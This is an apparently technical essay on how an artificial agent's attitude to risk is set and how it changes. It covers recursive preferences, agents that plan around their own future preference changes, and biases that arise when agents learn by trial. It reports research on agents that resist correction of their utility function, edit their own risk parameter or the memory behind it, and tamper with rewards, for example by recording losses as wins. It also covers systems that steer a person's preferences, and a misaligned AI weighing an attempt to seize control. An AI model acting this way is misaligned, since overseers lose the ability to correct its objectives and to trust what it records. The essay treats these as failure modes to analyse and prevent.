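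Even an agent whose attitude to risk doesn't depend on past rewards can violate this requirement. Suppose the agent values a plan by adding its current reward to a logarithmic certainty equivalent of its later rewards, without discounting. For two equally likely rewards, this certainty equivalent is the square root of their product. Plan A gives 100 now, then 10 if a fair coin lands heads or 90 if it lands tails. Plan B gives nothing now, then 105 on heads or 185 on tails. Plan A gives 5 more in total either way, but the agent values it at 100 + 30 = 130 and plan B at about 139.4, so it chooses plan B.

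The later rewards in plan B are 95 higher whichever way the coin lands, but their certainty equivalent is 109.4 higher because a logarithmic agent is less cautious about larger amounts. An agent that adds up its rewards avoids this mismatch only if its certainty equivalent rises by exactly 95 when every outcome rises by 95. Of the certainty equivalents based on expected utility, only the mean and the entropic formula have this property. An entropic agent with a fixed θ values plan A at exactly 5 more than plan B.

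Bommier and colleagues work out the form of every preference that is both recursive and monotone in this sense. Two well-known families qualify:

- Risk-sensitive preferences, which apply the entropic formula with a fixed θ at each step and discount the future at a constant rate.
- Uzawa–Epstein preferences, which take the plain average of the possible future values but let the current reward affect how much the future counts.

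The result excludes several models that Epstein and Zin proposed in 1989 and Weil in 1990. Economists use these models to separate an agent's attitude to risk from its attitude to uneven rewards over time. A common version combines the current reward c with the certainty equivalent CE of the future as

(c^ρ + β × CE^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ sets how readily the agent trades reward now for reward later, β is the discount factor, and another parameter, inside CE, sets the agent's risk aversion. The logarithmic agent above has this form with ρ and β both equal to 1. A designer who adopts the formula for its separate time and risk settings should therefore check whether the chosen combination of parameter values is monotone.

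Requiring monotone preferences leaves fewer models to choose from, but it makes the effects of the agent's risk coefficient more predictable. *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings* (Bommier and Le Grand, 2019) proves that with monotone recursive preferences, higher risk aversion always increases savings when future income is uncertain but interest rates are known. The result holds with borrowing limits and for many kinds of uncertain income.

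The restriction also affects agents that dislike not knowing the odds. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) find that if this dislike takes the usual convex form, recursivity allows only "variational" preferences. An agent with these preferences values a plan at its worst average over many possible sets of odds, with less plausible odds counting for less. Marinacci and colleagues propose a different notion of monotonicity to avoid the restriction.

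For agents with a moving θ, the stronger requirement can fail even if caution changes in the safe direction. Suppose the earlier program, which first tosses a coin for +10 or −10 and whose θ rises from 0.005 to 0.02 if it loses, must then take the +12 or −10 flip. Valued recursively, the two coins are worth −0.024 to it. If the first coin's result is known at once but paid only at the end, the program has not yet received a loss when it takes the second flip, so its θ stays at 0.005 and the two coins are worth 0.448. It would therefore accept 0.47 less in all four possible cases to postpone the payment.

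The same argument applies to any agent that ranks plans only by total reward when nothing is uncertain. If two plans give the same total in every case, the agent must value them equally under the stronger requirement, so its valuation cannot depend on when the payments arrive. A θ that reacts to payments as they arrive violates this if the reaction changes the value of any plan.

Any fixed, increasing utility function of the total satisfies the stronger requirement. One example is the logarithmic function of the trading program's balance described earlier. That program's attitude to risk varies with its past rewards, so it falls outside Bommier and colleagues' recursive class, but it always ranks a plan higher if the plan leaves it with more money in every case. A designer can therefore use a function of this kind to let past rewards affect caution while ensuring that the agent chooses whichever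 plan yields more in every case. With a θ that reacts to each payment, the designer can get at most plain monotonicity, and the agent may still give up reward to change when its gains and losses arrive.

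## Decide how the agent treats its own future changes

An agent with one fixed utility function of its total reward has no later taste that could conflict with its present one, and an agent that values plans recursively already accounts for its later tastes. But the designer of the trading program may have to work with an agent that judges every plan by its current θ, even though a loss will raise θ before the plan is finished. The designer then has to decide how the program should handle the conflict.

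The three standard approaches are naive, sophisticated and resolute choice. A naive agent ignores the coming change. It picks the plan it likes best now, then chooses again at the next step using its new preferences. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan among those it will carry out. A resolute agent picks the plan it likes best now and carries it out even if its preferences have changed. The analysis of naive and sophisticated choice goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s, and the philosopher Edward McClennen later argued for resolute choice.

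### An entry fee

Suppose the program must pay 0.2 to play the earlier two-coin game, in which losing the first flip raises its θ from 0.005 to 0.02 before it decides whether to accept the second. The fee does not count as a loss. Under the entropic formula, the fee lowers the value of every plan that involves playing by 0.2. Always accepting the second flip is then worth 0.248, accepting it only after a win is worth −0.119, and staying out is worth 0.

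| Agent | Pays the fee? | Takes the flip after a loss? | Value at the start (θ = 0.005) | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Yes | No | −0.119 | 0.30 |
| Sophisticated | No | Does not play | 0 | 0 |
| Resolute | Yes | Yes | 0.248 | 0.80 |

The naive program enters because it predicts that it will accept the flip every time, a plan worth 0.248. It then refuses the flip after a loss, so the plan it actually follows is worth −0.119 by its original standard. The sophisticated program predicts this refusal and stays out. The resolute program enters and accepts the flip even after a loss, so it follows the plan worth 0.248.

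The fee determines whether a tester can tell these agents apart. If it is below 0.081, they all enter, and the naive and sophisticated programs make identical choices throughout. If it is above 0.448, they all stay out.

The last column of the table shows that foresight does not always help. A risk-neutral principal would do better with the naive program than with the sophisticated one, because the naive program at least takes some profitable bets. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (Benkert, Matysková and Starkov, 2025) similarly finds that when a person's preferences may change between gathering information and acting on it, being naive about the change can be an advantage. This is hardly a reason to build naive agents, since the same kind of naivety let the trader sell the program a contract and then charge it to cancel.

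### Keeping a plan the agent no longer likes

The obvious objection to resolute choice is that it requires the agent to act against its present preference. After a loss, the program values the flip at −0.200 and refusing at 0. The first coin has landed and the fee is gone, so neither can be a reason to accept. It is unclear why a preference that the program no longer has should decide what it does.

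The usual reply, following McClennen, is that the agent should compare ways of choosing over the whole problem. An agent that can keep its plans gets opportunities that a sophisticated agent has to turn down, and it doesn't have to pay anyone to make it keep those plans. If it dropped a plan as soon as the plan became unpleasant, it would never have had a reason to start.

This reply is strongest when resoluteness leaves the agent better off by both its earlier and later standards. Here it fails by the later standard, because at θ = 0.02 entering and always accepting is worth about −1.39, and the more cautious program would rather have stayed out. The argument for taking the flip therefore depends on giving the original standard authority over the later one. It is hard to say why a person's earlier self should have that authority, but the designer of an artificial agent can ask which θ represents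 the principal's attitude to risk. If it is 0.005, the rise to 0.02 was a malfunction and the program should take the flip. If the principal also becomes more cautious after a loss, resoluteness means ignoring what the principal now wants.

Machina's rule leads to the same action in this example. When it is time for the flip, the resolute program still prefers to refuse and overrides that preference, while an agent that follows Machina's rule has no such preference to override.

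Resoluteness is therefore an odd thing to build on purpose, because a designer can get the planned behaviour more simply by fixing θ. If the program always keeps plans made at θ = 0.005, it behaves just like a program with θ fixed at 0.005, except when something unplanned comes up. Suppose that after a loss and the planned flip, θ is still 0.02 and someone unexpectedly offers a second, identical flip. The program refuses it, despite having just accepted the first. Fixing θ avoids this inconsistency.

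### Reasons to freeze, edit or steer θ

A sophisticated program that cannot resolve to keep its plans has a reason to prevent the change in θ that would make it break them. If it could freeze θ at 0.005 before the first coin lands, it would enter and get 0.248 instead of 0, so it would pay up to 0.248 for this ability. Without the entry fee, it would pay up to the commitment price of 0.367. An external contract would have the same effect, but someone would have to enforce it.

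If the program can also edit θ, it may not restore the old value. It would accept the flip at any later θ below about 0.0166, so in this problem it is indifferent between restoring 0.005 and setting θ to zero. But at zero, it would also accept a later offer of an even chance of +100 or −99, which is worth about −23 at θ = 0.005. If the program did not foresee such an offer when it edited θ, it had no reason to prefer 0.005 to zero.

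A program that can't change θ directly may still be able to influence it through the experiences that determine it. Suppose θ depends only on the latest outcome, and the program can arrange in advance for a small trade to follow any loss. The trade loses 0.1 overall but ends with a recorded win, so θ falls back to 0.005 before the flip. Entering is then worth about 0.195, which is better than staying out. The program must arrange this before the first coin lands, because after a loss it would no longer choose to take the flip.

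An agent can also steer θ by avoiding information. If the program doesn't see the first coin until it has decided about the second, a loss can't make it more cautious in that decision, so it would pay up to 0.248 to keep the result hidden until then. In Benkert and colleagues' main model, one person gathers information and another acts on it. The first may choose to gather none if he expects the second to overreact to it. A sophisticated agent is in a similar position with its later self.

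None of these incentives favours the attitude the designer intended. Suppose the program gains the ability to freeze θ only after a loss, when θ is 0.02, and that θ would otherwise fall back to 0.005 before the next flip. The program would then take that flip, which it values at −0.200 while θ is 0.02, so it would give up as much as 0.200 to keep θ where it is. Which attitude becomes permanent therefore depends on when the program learns that it can freeze θ.

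### Judging the future by present or future standards

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, work out when an agent would want to change itself. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. They measure performance by the agent's first utility function, which they assume captures what the designer wanted.

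They compare agents that evaluate the future in different ways. For a utility function u, a discount factor γ and a value V for everything that comes later, the "hedonistic" agent values an action as

E[u_next + γV]

where u_next is the utility function it will have after the action. The "ignorant" and "realistic" agents use the utility function they have now:

E[u_now + γV]

The ignorant agent calculates V as if it would keep its present policy however it modifies itself, while the realistic agent uses the policy it will actually follow. The last column below shows which version of the trading program most resembles each agent.

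| Agent | Judges the future by | Attitude to changing itself | Main danger | Similar trading program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future utility | Seeks it | Cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility | Recursive, with an editable θ |
| Ignorant | Present utility | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident | Naive |
| Realistic | Present utility | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction | Sophisticated |

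Everitt and colleagues prove that if utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, a hedonistic agent does best by giving itself a utility function that always returns 1. The agent's value is then 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9, whatever happens in the world. In their example, an agent playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it make this change, after which it has no reason to win.

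The ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two policies that take the same actions in the world but change the agent in different ways, so it has no incentive either to damage itself or to avoid doing so. The naive program fails in a similar way when it pays the fee, because it predicts its later choices using a policy it will no longer have when it makes them.

The reassuring result is for the realistic agent. If it starts with the best policy by the realistic standard, every policy it later switches to will choose actions that are just as good by its first utility function, in every situation it actually reaches. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already concluded that an agent of this type will not choose to change its utility function or its discounting. But the agent in that paper changes itself only if it expects a strict gain, while Everitt and colleagues allow the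 agent to break ties in any way.

An exponential utility function of the final total fits their model if it is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and counted at the last step. A realistic program that starts at θ = 0.005 would therefore never choose to raise its θ to 0.02 if that would make its decisions worse. But the theorem covers only changes that the agent chooses, so it doesn't apply when a loss raises θ automatically. It also covers only situations the agent expects to reach, which is why the program that set θ to zero could still go wrong when it received an unforeseen offer.

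A program that uses recursive valuation can fail in the same way as the hedonistic agent, because it values each branch with the θ it will have there. This is harmless as long as a fixed rule sets θ, but if the program can edit θ, it can assign a higher value to its future without changing what will happen. At θ = −1, it values the flip of +12 or −10 at about 11.3, because it gives almost no weight to the possible loss. Without the fee, setting its later θ to −1 raises the value of the two coins from 0.081 to about 11.06, so the program would give up nearly 11 in real reward to make the edit. The agent therefore must not be able to change the memory that determines θ. The sophisticated program judges outcomes by its present θ, so it doesn't have this reason to make itself risk-seeking.

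The realistic agent also has problems, which Everitt and colleagues discuss. If the designer got the first utility function wrong, the agent will resist having it corrected. If the agent is supposed to learn its utility function over time, it will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run. In the entry-fee example, a designer who decides that 0.005 was too bold and replaces it with 0.02 would be taking away something worth 0.248 to the program.

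The model also assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself will do. Everitt and colleagues list relaxing this assumption as an important next step. Under this model, a chess agent that keeps its utility function might still cheat by altering the chess program so that it reports wins.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, and describes design principles that together remove the incentive for either. In the trading program, rewriting the formula for θ would be tampering with the function. Recording a loss as a win would be tampering with an input, and the program could still do this if the designer protected only the formula.

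### Which preferences should count

An agent that judges the future by its present rewards has no direct reason to change them, but this approach assumes that the present rewards are the right ones. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question this assumption for AI systems that serve people, whose preferences change and can be influenced by the system.

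Their model extends the Markov decision process by tracking the person's cognitive state (preferences, beliefs and emotions) as well as the state of the environment. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another. The model is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

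The entry-fee example is ambiguous in this sense. The best policy at θ = 0.005 is to enter and always accept the flip, while the best policy at θ = 0.02 is to stay out. Carroll and colleagues point out that including the cognitive state in the agent's state does not settle which reward function to use. Likewise, the augmented state described earlier lets the program predict its θ after a loss, but the designer still has to decide whether that θ should count.

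Carroll and colleagues work through eight possible objectives, two of which correspond closely to the choices above. "Real-time reward" scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. "Initial reward" scores everything by the preferences the person had at the start. Carroll and colleagues place the reward-tampering work in the initial-reward group.

Real-time reward is flawed because it can reward an AI system for changing a person's preferences. Suppose a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. The first exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. If the system plans more than two steps ahead, it gets the most reward by converting him.

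They also prove a more general result for two reward functions with an irreversible switch from one to the other. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the switch than it could ever be without it, an agent that maximises real-time reward will cause the switch once its horizon is long enough. A recursive trading program has the same incentive. Suppose its θ is stuck at 0.02, so it refuses one flip per round, and it can pay 5 to lower θ permanently to 0.005. Each later flip is then worth 0.698 to it instead of 0, so it recovers the 5 after eight rounds.

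Initial reward avoids this but can lock in whatever preferences the person starts with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he changes his mind. Asking him again every so often doesn't help, because by then he says he wants to stay as he is. It would be equally useless for the trading program's designer to periodically ask it whether its θ was right, because the program would rate its current value best, whether that was 0.005 or 0.02.

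Using initial reward can even cause a person to lose the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that follows his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, although every step is worth −10 by his new preferences.

The other objectives are meant to limit the agent's influence. One allows only policies under which preferences develop as they would have if the agent had done nothing. This rules out paying the fee in the trading program's case, because playing creates a 50% chance that θ will rise. Another allows only policies that score at least as well as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have. The agent then chooses an allowed policy for which no other allowed policy scores better by one of those reward functions without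 scoring worse by another. This also keeps the program out, because entering is worse than staying out at θ = 0.02. Both objectives lead to the same choice as the sophisticated program's and forgo the 0.248.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either encourage unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful, and that there may be no general solution. The designer of a trading program has an easier problem, because the principal can choose a θ. The difficulty returns if the principal's attitude to risk changes with experience and the program is supposed to follow it. Suppose the designer rewards the program for the principal's satisfaction at each moment. After a loss has made the principal cautious, the program receives 0 per flip, but it receives 0.698 per flip if it persuades the principal to be bold again. The program needs to follow the principal's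 attitude without being rewarded for changing it.

### Caution that does not depend on wealth

A recent proposal for AI safety would avoid these conflicts by giving the agent an attitude to risk that its rewards cannot change. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that AI companies should try to make their systems cautious about resources such as money and computing power. A system that ended up with goals its developers didn't intend would then prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky attempt to seize control. The utility function that Forethought recommends is

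u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

Here w is the system's wealth, including the present value of its expected future payments, and α sets how cautious it is. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. The entropic formula uses the same exponential utility, with θ in place of α. In the running example, α is 0.01 per dollar, so an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38 to the system, and it would rather have $40 for certain.

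A system with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) would make the same choice between gambles with $1 or $1 million in the bank, whereas one with logarithmic utility would take bigger risks as its payments accumulated. Forethought prefers CARA partly because a system that approximates it should not become more inclined to rebel as it gets richer. CARA also simplifies training. Past payments and expected future payments don't affect which gamble is the correct choice, so someone scoring the system's choices doesn't need to know them.

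A system can maximise expected utility and still turn down the gamble with the higher expected payout. Expected utility theory only requires the system to weight the utility of each outcome by its probability, so utility does not have to rise in proportion to money. If an extra dollar adds more utility at $10 than at $1,000, this means only that the system prefers an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001. Forethought notes that this does not imply the system will work less hard for a dollar when it is rich, and that CARA satisfies all the standard axioms of expected utility.

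The main objection here is that a sophisticated system might reason its way out of this caution. At α = 0.01, it prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. Forethought admits that this seems unwise, but says the system would have no obvious reason to change. Because its preferences are coherent, nobody can exploit it with the usual sequences of losing trades.

The agent also wouldn't be persuaded by the argument that risks average out over many repetitions, which can undermine other forms of risk aversion. If a CARA agent dislikes each of several independent gambles, it also dislikes taking all of them together. At θ = 0.02, for example, the trading program values one flip at −0.200 and a hundred flips at −20, even though a hundred flips would earn 100 on average.

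This reply is convincing if the system really judges outcomes by the CARA function. It would then judge any change to α by its present α, and the theorem about realistic agents suggests that it would not choose a harmful one. But training might instead produce a system that values money in proportion to its amount and has only learned a habit of choosing cautiously. Each time that system took $40 instead of a 50% chance of $100, it would lose an average of $10 by its own standard, so a realistic agent of this kind would have good reason to get rid of the habit.

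Forethought argues that training would change the system's values and not just its habits. Suppose a system wants to make as many paperclips as possible on average, knows that each unit of resources makes one more paperclip, and chooses whatever it believes best serves its goal. It must then be risk-neutral about resources. Training it to be cautious must therefore change its values, its beliefs about resources, or its basic rationality. Forethought conjectures that its values would change, because a system with mistaken beliefs or poor reasoning would do badly in the rest of its training. That is plausible, but a habit confined to the kinds of gambles used in training might barely hurt the system's performance elsewhere.

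Forethought also expects real systems to approximate CARA only loosely. Limits on computation will leave them open to some exploitation, which Forethought argues they could not fix by revising their preferences. But a system could also fall short because its caution fades as the stakes grow, and revising its preferences might well remove that inconsistency, by making it either more or less cautious. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. It reports that in initial experiments on language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to extremely high ones. Those experiments did not test whether a system would keep its caution if it could edit it.

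## Correct risk aversion that comes from learning by trial

Forethought wants developers to train caution into their systems on purpose. But an agent can also become cautious when its designer told it only to maximise its average reward. After a run of bad luck, it stops trying a risky option before it has learned what the option is worth. This is a faulty estimate, one of the four possible causes of a change in risk attitude, so the fix is to change how the agent learns.

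### Bad luck that never gets corrected

Suppose a risky option pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, for an average of +0.2, while a safe option always pays 0. A learner chooses the risky option until the average payoff it has seen from that option falls below zero, then switches to the safe one. After that it learns nothing more about the risky option, so it never switches back.

This learner quits the first time its losses outnumber its wins. Let h be the probability that this ever happens. With probability 0.4 the learner loses the first round and quits at once. With probability 0.6 it wins, and then its total has to fall by one step twice before it quits, each time with probability h:

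h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one applies because the option's average payoff is positive. So the learner abandons the better option for good with probability 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. About half of such learners quit within three rounds.

Errors in the other direction don't last, because a learner that overrates the risky option keeps choosing it and discovers its mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this one-sidedness the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on one, even a cold one. They show that it biases learning against risky and novel options, and offer it as an alternative explanation for behaviour usually attributed to risk aversion or resistance to change.

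If the trading program used this rule to learn whether to take its flip of +12 or −10, it would have about an 87% chance of giving up on the flip, even though the flip earns 1 on average.

Patience helps. If the learner has to try the risky option 10 times before it may quit, the probability that it ever abandons the option falls from 67% to 41%, and with 100 compulsory tries, to about 3.5%. But Denrell and March warn that this protection also makes learners persist with bad options. If the odds were reversed, so that the risky option lost 0.2 on average, the impatient learner would lose only 1 before quitting, while the learner with 100 compulsory tries would lose about 20.

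The effect persists even when the learner uses better statistical methods. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows that a risk-neutral learner may come to prefer a sure thing to a symmetric gamble with the same mean, even if it follows an optimal learning policy. Trying an option that looks bad means giving up expected reward, so at some point it is rational to stop trying it. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell proves that the bias remains when a low estimate only makes the learner choose an option less often, rather than stop choosing it, and that most Bayesian learners underestimate an option's value.

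The same process can also make a learner look risk-seeking. An option that pays +1 nine times out of ten and otherwise loses 9 is worth 0 on average, but more than half of learners will see no loss in their first six tries. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* confirms that risk-seeking behaviour can arise when the rare outcomes are bad.

Learning by trial does not always make people risk averse. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert ran two experiments in which the chances of a good payoff changed over time, and the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. Participants were more likely to repeat a risky choice after a win than after a loss, but this reaction did not lead to lasting avoidance. A designer should therefore check whether an agent shows the effect rather than assume it does.

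### How fast learning imitates a risk coefficient

Most learning agents never rule an option out completely. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (Toyokawa, Gaissmaier and Liljeholm, 2022) uses a standard model in which the learner moves its estimate of an option a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way towards each new payoff. The learner chooses the option with the higher estimate more often, and a parameter β controls how strongly it favours that option. In the paper's main example, the safe option always pays 1, and the risky option's payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Using an earlier derivation, the paper reports that the learner ends up preferring the safe option whenever α(β + 1) is more than 2.

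The estimate of the risky option keeps fluctuating around 1.5, with a variance of α/(2 − α). When it happens to be low, the learner waits a long time before trying the option again, so it spends more time with low estimates than with high ones. If these waiting times are taken into account, the learner chooses the risky option exactly as often in the long run as it would if its estimate were fixed at

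1.5 − (β/2) × α/(2 − α)

This is the entropic certainty equivalent of the fluctuating estimate, with β in place of θ. The sharpness of the learner's choices, β, therefore acts like a risk coefficient, although the learner has none.

With α = 0.5 and β = 6, the formula gives 0.5, and the learner takes the risky option in only about 5% of rounds. A learner using the true averages would take it in 95%. Lowering α to 0.1 raises the formula's value to 1.34 and the share of risky choices to 89%, but the learner then adapts more slowly when the odds change.

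Toyokawa and colleagues also found, in simulations and in experiments with 585 people, that copying other people's choices can counteract the bias by leading learners back to an option they would otherwise avoid. This could help agents that can see one another's choices, but in the simulations a strong tendency to follow the majority sometimes made the bias worse.

### A theorem about ε-greedy learning

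In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) prove a strong version of the result for ε-greedy, a simple and widely used learning algorithm. In each round, it picks an option at random with probability ε, and otherwise picks the option with the highest average payoff so far. They call an algorithm risk-neutral if it eventually chooses options with equal expected payoffs equally often.

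Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The exploration rate ε falls to zero over time, but slowly enough that the expected number of random rounds grows without limit.
- One option gives a sure payoff, and no other option has a higher mean.
- The other options have continuous payoff distributions that are symmetric about their means. (The result also holds for a fair coin that pays +1 or −1.)

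Under these conditions, the probability that the algorithm chooses the sure option approaches 1, even if a risky option is exactly as good on average.

The proof sets the sure payoff to zero and follows the running total of the risky option's payoffs. While the total is positive, the risky option looks better, so the algorithm chooses it almost every round and the total keeps changing. While the total is negative, it changes only in the rare rounds when the algorithm chooses at random. Each change is as likely to be up as down, but the total stays negative much longer than it stays positive because it changes so rarely there.

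To make this exact, Haupt and Narayanan look at the time since the total last crossed zero, which grows without limit. If the total had been positive all that time, it would have made nearly one move per round without returning to zero. The chance that a random walk stays positive for n moves is about 1/√(πn), which goes to zero as n grows.

The size of the effect is easiest to see if ε is fixed. With two options and ε = 0.01, the total moves in 99.5% of rounds when it is positive and in 0.5% when it is negative. In the long run, the risky option then looks better in a share of rounds equal to

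√0.005 / (√0.005 + √0.995) ≈ 6.6%

In simulations, Haupt and Narayanan found that the bias also appears with skewed payoffs and with means other than zero. When no option is completely safe, the algorithm still favours the less variable ones but does not choose them exclusively.

An agent loses no average reward by choosing the safer of two equally good options, but this bias can still be unfair. For example, a lender's algorithm might turn away applicants whose group has a more variable credit history but the same expected repayment. The bias also reduces reward when the risky option is better. In one simulation, the risky option gave rewards from −1 to 1.2, with a mean of 0.1, against a guaranteed reward of 0. The algorithm is guaranteed to find the better option eventually, but the bias lasted a long time. The exploration rate in round t was 1/t, so only about 14 of the first million rounds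 would be random, shared among three options.

### Two corrections and their costs

Haupt and Narayanan's first correction divides each payoff by the square root of the probability that the algorithm would choose that option at the time, so payoffs from unlikely choices count more. In the example with ε fixed at 0.01, a payoff that arrives while the risky option looks worse counts about 14 times as much as usual. The running total then moves rarely but in large steps when it is negative, and often but in small steps when it is positive. The variance per round is the same in both cases, so each option looks better half the time.

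The usual statistical correction divides by the probability itself. Although this makes the estimate unbiased, Haupt and Narayanan found in simulations that it makes the learner risk-seeking. In the same example, the rare steps become 200 times their normal size, and the risky option looks better in about 93% of rounds.

The square-root correction is guaranteed only for two options, both with a mean of zero, one of which is a sure payoff. It also needs much more exploration, with ε equal to t^(−1/2+κ) for some κ between 0 and 1/2. (The theorem as printed lacks the minus sign, but the appendix includes it.) At the simulated rate of t^(−0.49), the algorithm makes about 2,250 random choices in the first million rounds instead of 14. With a third, worse option added, the learner was no longer risk-neutral. The weighted averages are also no longer forecasts of the payoffs, so the designer can't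 use them for planning.

The second correction adds a bonus to options that the algorithm has rarely tried:

average payoff so far + ρ√(ln t / N)

Here N is the number of times the algorithm has chosen the option, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. The algorithm returns to an option that started badly because the option's bonus grows while it goes unchosen. If ρ is large enough, the bonus makes the algorithm risk-neutral among any number of options that share the highest mean. In simulations, ρ = 2 was large enough, but ρ = 0.02 was not.

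The drawback is that bad options also get more tries. With ρ = 2, an option that is worse by 0.2 per round gets roughly 530 tries in the first 10,000 rounds, for a total loss of just over 100. That may be acceptable for a program that recommends films, but it is a poor choice for an agent that can go broke, like the ones in the survival bandit.

### Caution that the designer put there

A learner can also avoid risk because its learning rule tells it to. In a design by Mihatsch and Neuneier, the learner responds differently to good and bad surprises. If a payoff is higher than its estimate V, it moves V up by a fraction α₊ of the difference, and if the payoff is lower, it moves V down by a fraction α₋. With small rates, V settles where the upward and downward moves balance:

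α₊ × E[max(X − V, 0)] = α₋ × E[max(V − X, 0)]

For the option that pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, this becomes 0.6α₊(1 − V) = 0.4α₋(1 + V). If the rates are equal, V is the mean, 0.2. If α₊ is twice α₋, V is 0.5. If α₋ is twice α₊, V is −0.14, so the learner prefers a sure 0. It does so whenever α₋ is more than 1.5 times α₊.

No single θ gives an entropic agent this attitude to risk at all stakes. Doubling every payoff doubles V, so the learner is equally cautious at small and large stakes, whereas an entropic agent is almost risk-neutral when the stakes are small.

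Unequal learning rates also occur in people, and they may change with experience. *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning*, a study of adolescents, found higher learning rates from positive surprises than from negative ones, and some evidence that a period of isolation raised the rates. If an artificial agent's two rates changed by different proportions after losses, its attitude to risk would change, even if it had no variable called θ.

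Changing what the agent experiences in training can also build in caution. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained agents in environments where outcomes seemed to depend on what the agents planned to do. If the environment made those plans more likely to succeed, the agents became risk-seeking when tested. This attitude comes from unrepresentative experience but persists after training, which makes it harder to tell a faulty estimate from a taste, so the designer has to ask whether the distortion was intended.

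### Show the learner what it missed

Three agents might refuse the +1 or −1 option for different reasons. The table gives the value each would place on the option after seeing its payoff in a very large number of rounds, including rounds in which the agent chose the safe option.

| Why the agent refuses | Value after full information | Does it still refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| It had bad luck and stopped trying | 0.20 | No |
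| It has a risk coefficient of θ = 0.5 | −0.05 | Yes |
| It learns twice as fast from bad surprises | −0.14 | Yes |

The most direct check is therefore to supply the missing outcomes. For the first agent, 100 outcomes are usually enough, since only about 2% of samples of that size have a negative average. The fast learner with α = 0.5 and β = 6 would choose its risky option in about 78% of rounds instead of 5%. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* likewise concludes that information about forgone payoffs increases risk taking, in line with experiments on people.

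Risk aversion built into a learner's objective remains when the learner has full information, and can still be hard to satisfy. Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao (2019), in *Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning*, studied learners that penalise variance in each round's payoff. Switching between options with different mean payoffs adds to this variance. As a result, in the worst case such a learner keeps losing a fixed amount per round compared with the best policy, even if it sees the outcome of every option.

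If the tester can't get the missing outcomes, the tester can force the agent to try the option, which works for the same reason as compulsory tries and has the same drawback. The tester can also reweight the agent's records, dividing by the full choice probability to get an unbiased estimate. This is safe as long as the tester only compares the estimate with the agent's own and doesn't let the agent use it to choose. But reweighting requires a record of the choice probabilities, and it fails if the agent has stopped trying the option altogether, because there are no new payoffs to reweight.

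If the agent's risk attitude also depends on its reward history, the tester must present the missing outcomes as information, not as rewards. Otherwise a displayed loss might raise θ, and the test would change the risk attitude it was meant to measure.

When such an agent passes up an option, that option's payoff in the round is also only part of what it missed, because a different payoff would have changed its later choices. *Where Should Learning Live?* (2026) compares ways of adapting an agent, and it therefore evaluates each candidate on the history that would have resulted if the agent had used that candidate throughout. If the learner gets only one such evaluation per round, one term in the bound on its loss becomes 4K times as large, where K is the number of candidates. If it gets none, the bound grows in proportion to T^(2/3) over T rounds.

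A learned model may be able to fill in the missing outcomes with fewer real trials. *Look Back* (2026) trains a model to predict what other actions would have led to in the same circumstances. In a simple test, the model's predictions replaced three of every four real trials, and the agent learned as well as it did from the true outcomes. But if the model is used as a check and was trained on the agent's own unlucky sample, it could reproduce the agent's mistake.

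### Language models that learn from experience

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, put language models in a situation where the hot stove effect could occur. Each model received nine offers in a row to write a piece of code, earning $1 if the code worked and paying $1 if it didn't. On average, it could solve half of the tasks. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined, and it learned the result only if it accepted.

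Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about 50% by the fifth offer, although its stated chance of success fell much less. GPT 4.1 hardly changed. Every model remained overconfident, so becoming more cautious raised profits. The hot stove effect, by contrast, makes a learner too pessimistic.

Barkan and colleagues estimated each model's risk aversion from the stated chance of success above which it accepted. A risk-neutral contractor would accept above 50%. A threshold of 70%, for example, corresponds to θ = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 per dollar. By this measure, all the models were risk-averse, and most were less so after losing more than $2.

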